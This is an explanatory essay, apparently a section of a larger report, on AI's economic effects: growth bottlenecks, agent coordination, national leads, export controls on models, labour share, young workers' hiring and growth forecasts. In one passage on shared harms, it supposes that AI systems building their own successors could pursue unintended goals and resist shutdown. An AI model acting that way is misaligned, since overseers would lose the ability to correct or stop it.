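The bottleneck calculation partly supports the baseline. If 30 percent of the economy became free over 15 years, the 43 percent gain would add about 2.4 percentage points a year, raising annual growth from its ordinary 2 percent to about 4.5 percent. If all the freed workers and capital were put to other uses within the 15 years, growth would be about 7 percent a year.

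Moll and Imas list what double-digit growth would require:

- fast automation in every part of the economy
- continued high spending on the things machines make
- buyers for the extra output, and firms willing to invest in producing it
- no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain
- explosive progress in technology because AI automates research

The requirement about spending matters because growth statistics weight each industry by how much people spend on it. If half of all spending goes to automated industries that grow by 30 percent a year, and the other half to industries that grow by 2 percent, total growth is 16 percent. But if automated goods become so cheap that only a tenth of spending goes to them, total growth drops to 4.8 percent, even though the automated industries still grow by 30 percent a year.

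The requirement about research seems too strict, since Trammell and Korinek show that machines that build machines can produce rapid growth with fixed technology. It may still hold in practice over the next 15 years, because today's robots can't run a mine or a chip factory by themselves and somebody has to invent ones that can. Moll and Imas make their strongest case about timing. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and somebody could accept everything they say and still expect explosive growth in the 2050s.

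Moll has also bet $40,000 on a related question. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side wins unless American output per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 in total against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, MacAskill's side only needs to think the chance of such growth is above 20 percent for the bet to be worth taking.

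### Agents that have to work together

Bottlenecks can also occur between tasks, when one worker hands work to the next. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, distinguish an AI agent's competence at individual skills, such as coding, from its ability to coordinate with other agents. They argue that the economy changes when AI passes a threshold in each, and that most tests measure only competence.

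For example, suppose a project needs 20 handovers between agents, and every agent does its own part perfectly. If nine in ten handovers succeed, the project succeeds only 12 percent of the time. If 99 in 100 succeed, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Making the agents better programmers would not change either figure. This could explain why AI has improved so much while the economy looks almost the same, and why a modest improvement in coordination could have sudden effects.

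Better coordination might change the size of companies too. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a company grows until doing one more thing itself costs more than buying it from someone else, and that this cost rises partly because large organisations are hard to manage. Imas expects that agents will remove this limit if they work together well enough, and that the effects will show up in wages before employment or market structure. If an American company could manage millions of agents as easily as a small team, it might stop buying services from suppliers in Bangalore or Manila, even if their work was as good as ever.

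### Ideas spread more easily than machines

Which countries gain depends partly on whether growth comes from ideas or from machines. If AI in California discovers how to make a battery with half the materials, factories in California and Indonesia can both use the design. But a robot can only work in one place at a time. The gains from research therefore tend to spread between countries, while the gains from machines that build more machines go to whoever owns the machines.

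Suppose machines do all the work, and new ideas triple what each machine can produce anywhere in the world. If the leading country also builds ten times as many machines per person, its output per person rises 30-fold. In a country that only copies the ideas, output per person rises threefold. People there are much richer than before, but the ratio of the leading country's output per person to theirs has grown tenfold.

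Patents and secrecy slow the spread of ideas, and Indonesia needs a battery factory before it can use the design. AI is partly like an idea and partly like a machine. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and a rival that can't copy it can train its own model on the better one's answers, a method called distillation. But running the model takes chips and electricity, so a country with 0.1 percent of the world's compute can run roughly 0.1 percent of the world's AI agents, even if the model is free.

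If bottlenecks persist, the countries that lead in AI may keep less of the gain. In the calculation at the start of this section, tasks that become free earn nothing, and all income goes to the other 70 percent. If competition drives the price of AI desk work close to zero, the income goes to people who do physical work and to owners of land and minerals, many of them in poorer countries. This was the more favourable case in the earlier discussion of trade, where AI replaced skilled workers first. Full automation removes this advantage, and the income goes to whoever owns the machines and the resources they need.

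### When a short lead becomes permanent

Being a year behind matters little to a country at present growth rates, but it would matter a great deal if growth became explosive. The table compares two countries that follow identical paths, one later than the other.

| Time for output to double | Leader's output if the other country is 1 year behind | Leader's output if it is 3 years behind |
|---|---|---|
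| 23 years (growth of 3 percent) | 1.03 times the follower's | 1.09 times |
| 4 years | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 64 times |

In Latham-Proença's simulation, a ten-year lag opens a nearly fivefold gap that never closes, because growth ends up equally fast with and without the delay. The gap persists partly because the simulation lets growth continue at a constant rate. If technology has a limit, the leader reaches it first and slows down, and a follower that can still build machines and copy ideas eventually reaches it too.

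A lasting lead therefore requires more than being early. The leader might claim scarce resources before others can, such as mineral deposits or the best sites for power stations, or it might use its strength to stop rivals from catching up. Military power is the most worrying route, because a country that doubled its drone output every six months would produce 64 times as many drones as a neighbour three years behind on the same path. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that such an explosion could severely erode the checks on power between states and within governments and companies.

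A country could also gain this advantage long before its growth figures show it. Trammell and Korinek point out that an explosion confined to software could accelerate without showing up in ordinary economic statistics. A government might gain far better hackers and weapons designers while its economy still grew by 3 percent a year, so other countries could not rely on growth figures to see that they were falling behind.

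*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes radical concentration of the world economy as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with very large consequences. That seems about right for a permanent lead held by one country. Growth would have to be fast enough to turn a lead of months into a decisive advantage before rivals copy, steal or buy what they lack. The best open models are only months behind the leaders, so a monopoly on ideas is hard to keep. Chips are easier to withhold because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. A country like Malawi would be far behind all the leaders, so a contest between two or three of them might be little better for it than a single winner.

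### Who controls access to the best AI

Both leading countries took steps in 2026 that affect who can use advanced AI. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

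A bank in Nairobi that had built its software around one of the withdrawn models would have lost access to it for 19 days. The bank could have switched to another model, so the harm would have been small, but it would have had no say in the decision to withdraw it. If AI did most of a country's office work and a single supplier was far ahead, a withdrawal like this would disrupt much of that work.

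China's proposed rules would work differently. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reports that on October 16 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

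Under these rules, a Kenyan company could keep using a restricted Chinese model, but the model would run on computers its supplier controls, and the supplier could later cut the company off. A model the company has already downloaded is safer because no government can easily take it back. But it will fall behind newer models, and in an intelligence explosion that might happen within months.

Neither government was trying to keep poor countries from using AI. The Chinese commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and the American restriction lasted less than three weeks. The episodes are better evidence that governments can restrict access to AI than that they intend to. Poor countries could reduce the risk by using models from several suppliers and keeping copies of open ones, ideally with enough shared computing power in their region to run them.

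### Harms that every country would share

A country can miss the gains from an intelligence explosion and still suffer the damage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists loss of control among the extreme risks. If AI systems designed their own successors faster than people could check them, the successors might pursue goals that nobody intended and resist attempts to shut them down. Even a country with no AI laboratory, such as Burundi, would have no way to avoid such a disaster.

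Serious harm could also come well before rapid growth. Jones points out that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link is enough to break a chain. Under the formula at the start of this section, making a task worth 5 percent of the economy free and unlimited raises output by about 5 percent, while cutting the same task to a tenth of its normal level lowers output by 31 percent. Jones gives the example of a bad actor using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an AI would not need robots, and it could exist while economic growth was still close to 2 percent.

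Some of these dangers would hurt rich countries more. A Malawian family that grows its own food and pays in cash could get through a failure of electronic payments better than a family in Seattle. But a pandemic would probably be worse in Malawi, which has few doctors and little money for vaccines.

The countries that would gain most from faster AI development also make the decisions about it. Suppose faster development would make people in the leading country 30 times richer and people elsewhere three times richer, with the same chance of catastrophe for everyone. The leading country might accept a risk that the others would refuse but have no say in. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that policymakers get a clearer view of how far companies have automated AI research, and develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Only governments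 with leading AI companies or essential suppliers on their territory can do much of this directly.

Poor countries would not necessarily want the slowest possible pace, because delay would also postpone cheaper medicines and better seeds, which could save many lives where they are scarcest. Trammell and Korinek add that too much caution may increase long-term risk by delaying beneficial technology. Malawi's government could reasonably want rich countries to move quickly on malaria vaccines and slowly on AI that designs its own successors, but the same general-purpose systems may be able to do both kinds of work.

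## What growth, jobs and forecasts show so far

AI has had little visible effect so far on growth or total employment in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. That doesn't rule out any of the three scenarios, because each would change some economic figures years before others.

| Scenario | Early signs | Later signs |
|---|---|---|
| AI costs more than workers in low-wage countries | Hiring for exposed jobs falls in rich countries but holds up elsewhere | Hiring falls in poorer countries too, as machines get cheaper |
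| Full replacement | Firms hire fewer beginners, and the labour share falls while wages still rise | Average wages fall and unemployment rises |
| Intelligence explosion | AI research speeds up, and real interest rates rise as investors prepare for faster growth | World output grows far faster than 3 percent a year |

As earlier sections described, adverts for jobs that AI can easily do fell much more in high-income countries than elsewhere, and Anthropic appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as before. The other early signs are harder to interpret because most could also have causes unrelated to AI.

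### Productivity

American productivity (output per hour of work) grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest quarter since 2020. But an annual rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace lasted all year, so it exaggerates short spurts. Productivity was up 2.4 percent from a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous 12 years but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

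The recovery also began too early for AI to explain most of it. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). There is no sign of robots transforming factories, since manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the past year.

Even if AI were raising productivity growth, the effect would be hard to see. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI was relevant to about 14 percent of the work people do, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. If AI makes that work 35 percent more productive, the total gain is about half a percent, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared. The bureau's revisions are larger than that. Its first estimate for the past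 year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the current one.

Some benefits of AI never appear in output figures. If a family plans its garden with a free chatbot instead of paying a designer, the family is better off but measured output falls.

### The labour share

The labour share has changed more clearly. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 percent of output in American non-farm businesses, the lowest since the bureau's records began in 1947. A broader measure from the Commerce Department shows the same trend. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

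Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of national income happened before generative AI existed. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

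Economists disagree about why the labour share has fallen. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists automation, workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record income. For example, if a dentist turns a practice into a company and takes the earnings as profit, the labour share falls even though nobody has lost work.

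The labour share has recently fallen faster, from 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.7 percent in the third. If that pace continued, it would be a serious sign of replacement, but two quarters are too few to establish a trend. The AI boom could also lower the labour share without replacing anyone, because chip companies make very large profits with relatively few workers.

After inflation, workers' hourly pay still rose 0.7 percent over the past year, while output per hour rose 2.4 percent. Korinek and Suh's model predicts this combination for a partly automated economy, but one would also expect it if workers had simply lost bargaining power.

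### Hiring of young workers

The best evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from payroll records covering millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no widespread job losses across the economy up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. If employment in both groups started at 100 and grew to 110 in the less exposed occupations, it would be about 89 in the most exposed ones. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

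The gap is growing. Leng Mou (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that it was about 15 percent in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people and is concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks for people instead of helping them. In occupations where AI mostly helps people, employment is flat or rising.

That pattern fits the early stage of replacement well. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or allow for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

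Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same effect in unemployment and didn't find it. They used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, so they compared 2026 with earlier summers. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump or rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

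Both findings can be correct. If a graduate can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls without unemployment rising. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest effect. Other research is divided too. Fairlie and Wu cite four studies that find sizeable declines in exposed jobs and four that find limited effects or other explanations.

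In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 percent said AI had helped them get promoted. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes the survey, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned. Across the whole workforce, 3 percent would be about five million people, but this estimate is based on fewer than 40 respondents who reported losing a job. It also leaves out people who were never hired and so had no job to lose, the group most affected in the payroll data.

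### Interest rates as a signal

Interest rates could give an earlier warning of explosive growth than output does. People who expect to be twice as rich in five years have less reason to save now, and firms that expect a boom want to borrow to build machines. Both push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. A standard formula is:

real interest rate = ρ + η × expected growth

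ρ (impatience) and η (reluctance to postpone consumption) are the same quantities as in the earlier calculation of 18 percent growth. If ρ is 1 percent and η is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and 15 percent growth gives a rate of 16 percent. With Korinek and Suh's values, growth of 18 percent gives a rate of 40 percent.

The recent pressure on American interest rates appears to have a different cause. In *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, Rugaber (2026) reports that many officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, support raising rates because inflation has accelerated. Many of them blame data-centre construction for rising prices. This is a sign of heavy investment in AI, but it doesn't show that investors expect explosive growth. Long-term rates on inflation-protected bonds would be a better test,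 since people who buy them have to think about the economy decades ahead.

Even those rates would be an imperfect signal, because workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes rates down, and investors may be wrong about the technology. Low rates would therefore be evidence that explosive growth is not widely expected, but only weak evidence that it will not happen.

Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has argued that AI could allow lower interest rates by letting the economy grow without inflation. In November, he also warned that disappointing returns on AI could lower share prices and raise unemployment. Such a slump would eliminate jobs even if AI had replaced nobody, so rising unemployment alone would not show that full replacement had begun. EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026) reports that participants in Warsh's task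 force disagree about how much AI will change jobs and growth.

Higher American interest rates make new dollar loans more expensive for indebted governments in poor countries, whether rates rise because lenders expect an AI boom or because the Federal Reserve is fighting inflation caused by data centres.

### Three cases for 2030

Korinek and colleagues calculate what the United States would look like in 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI. Their September 2026 paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI and benefits if people expect it to be transformative. But the paper gives the basis for each assumption, so readers can check or change it, and assigns no probabilities to the three cases.

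The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, such as managers, programmers and office staff, hold 62.4 percent of jobs, and AI can take over some of their tasks. It doesn't directly affect everyone else, such as builders and electricians. The amount of work involving AI is:

share of work done with AI = share AI could do × how much of that people use it for

In the extreme case, AI could do 50 percent of all work, and people use it for 60 percent of that. They therefore use AI for 30 percent of all work, or almost half of today's cognitive work. The table shows the results at the start of 2030.

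| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32.4 percent higher |
| Annual growth (2 percent without AI) | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour share (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
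| Cognitive workers' wages compared with no AI | 0.4 percent higher | 0.3 percent lower | 11.5 percent lower |
| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | 1.1 percent higher | 5.9 percent higher | 33.6 percent higher |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The modest case would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation in growth. In the substantial case, the economy grows faster than the 4.7 percent reached at the height of the dot-com boom. In the extreme case, the labour share falls more in under four years than it has since 1960.

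Other workers gain because their tasks become the bottleneck. If AI makes house designs almost free, builders want more electricians, and electricians' pay rises. Unemployment still rises because few laid-off programmers can quickly become electricians. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government could keep cognitive workers' total income at its no-AI level with transfers of about 9 percent of national output, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

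The wage results are much less certain than they appear in the table. In the extreme case, average wages end up 9 percent below the no-AI level if the economy can add capital only slowly, but 30 percent above it if the economy can add as much as it needs at the usual cost. How much workers lose in pay rather than jobs also depends on how quickly wages adjust. If wages adjusted fully, cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than without AI, but their unemployment rate would be only 2.6 percent.

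Even the extreme case falls well short of AGI. The model leaves out advances in robotics, and AI speeds up research only slightly because physical experiments limit how fast research can go. The model also omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce an intelligence explosion. The extreme case's 15 percent growth would fade once AI had taken over the cognitive work, unless robots or faster research then drove growth. The model covers only the United States, so it cannot show how any of the cases would affect wages in Bangladesh or Malawi.

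### Why today's figures can't settle it

All three cases start from the same position in mid-2026, and nearly all of the difference in their economic results appears after 2027. Current growth figures therefore can't show which case the United States is in. The amount of work done with AI would differ between the cases sooner. The following figures come from applying the model's formulas to the years in between.

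| Share of all work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6 percent | 5.3 percent | 12 percent |
| Start of 2030 | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |

By mid-2027, AI would be involved in more than twice as much work in the extreme case as in the modest one. Surveys of firms are not designed to measure how much work involves AI. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers, according to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. Use has grown since. But a law firm counts as a user whether it drafts one letter a month with AI or every contract, so the share of firms using AI could level off while the amount of work done with it kept doubling.

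### What the public and experts expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. About a quarter of respondents said AI could already build and maintain a working software product. 52 percent expected it to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. 39 percent expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, and another 40 percent thought it never would.

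When Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into the model, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, very close to the substantial case. The two are similar partly because they took the model's remaining assumptions from that case. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for this calculation, and the middle half of their results ranged from 3 to 10 percent.

People forecast much less growth when asked about it directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with excellent track records, and 401 members of the public. According to the abstract, the median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with standard forecasts of 1.7 to 2 percent. The median respondents also expected only a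 small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, about what an ageing population would cause anyway.

The two surveys took place at different times and asked different questions, but the contrast is large. Either people underestimate how much the AI they expect would change the economy, or the model's estimate is too high. The forecasters answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so some of them might now expect more.

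Published forecasts vary far more widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists many of them, including a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. In the same estimate, AI replaces 7 percent of American jobs, assists 63 percent and leaves 30 percent unaffected. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the full range at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. After ten years, the economy would be about 1 percent larger than without AI under the lowest forecast, and about 13 times as large under the highest.

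### Two kinds of disagreement

Growth forecasts can differ because forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute separated these two disagreements by asking for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) notes that even in the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to people. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks.

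The institute's results imply a chance of about 14 percent for rapid progress. As Cunningham noted, experts thought such progress would add only about 1.5 percentage points to growth, while in Latham-Proença's simulation full automation adds 16. The table shows the average growth forecast implied by each combination of beliefs, if growth would otherwise be 2 percent.

| Chance of rapid progress | If it adds 1.5 points to growth | If it adds 16 points |
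|---|---|---|
| 14 percent | 2.2 percent | 4.2 percent |
| 100 percent | 3.5 percent | 18 percent |

If the typical expert became certain of rapid AI progress, their forecast would rise by only 1.3 points. To forecast explosive growth, they would also have to change their mind about the economic effects of that progress. But some of that disagreement may be about what AI will be able to do, because people still do some tasks in the rapid scenario, whereas the 16-point figure is based on machines doing everything.

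In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with the AI industry mainly about AI's effects. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will matter more than progress in AI. A hospital may have an AI that diagnoses patients accurately and still need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and agree who is liable for mistakes. They don't treat such obstacles as permanent. If slow clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want researchers to find ways to speed them up.

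They also disagree to some extent about capability. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is a good reason not to judge AI's research ability from tests with fixed answers, but the result may not hold for long, and they plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

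Their view of organisations fits the current evidence well, since people use AI for only about a tenth of the work it could help with. Moll and Imas also expect "long and variable lags" between better AI and faster growth. But competition could shorten the lags. A new accounting firm built around AI has no old procedures to change, and it could take customers from firms that adapt slowly. More capable AI might also need less reorganisation, because a firm could instruct it much as it would a new employee.

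If Kapoor and colleagues are right, poor countries could wait longer for the benefits of AI than the adoption-lag formula implies, because the formula covers the cost of machines but not the shortage of managers who can reorganise work around them. A factory in Lilongwe could then afford AI years before anyone there had the time and skills to use it well.
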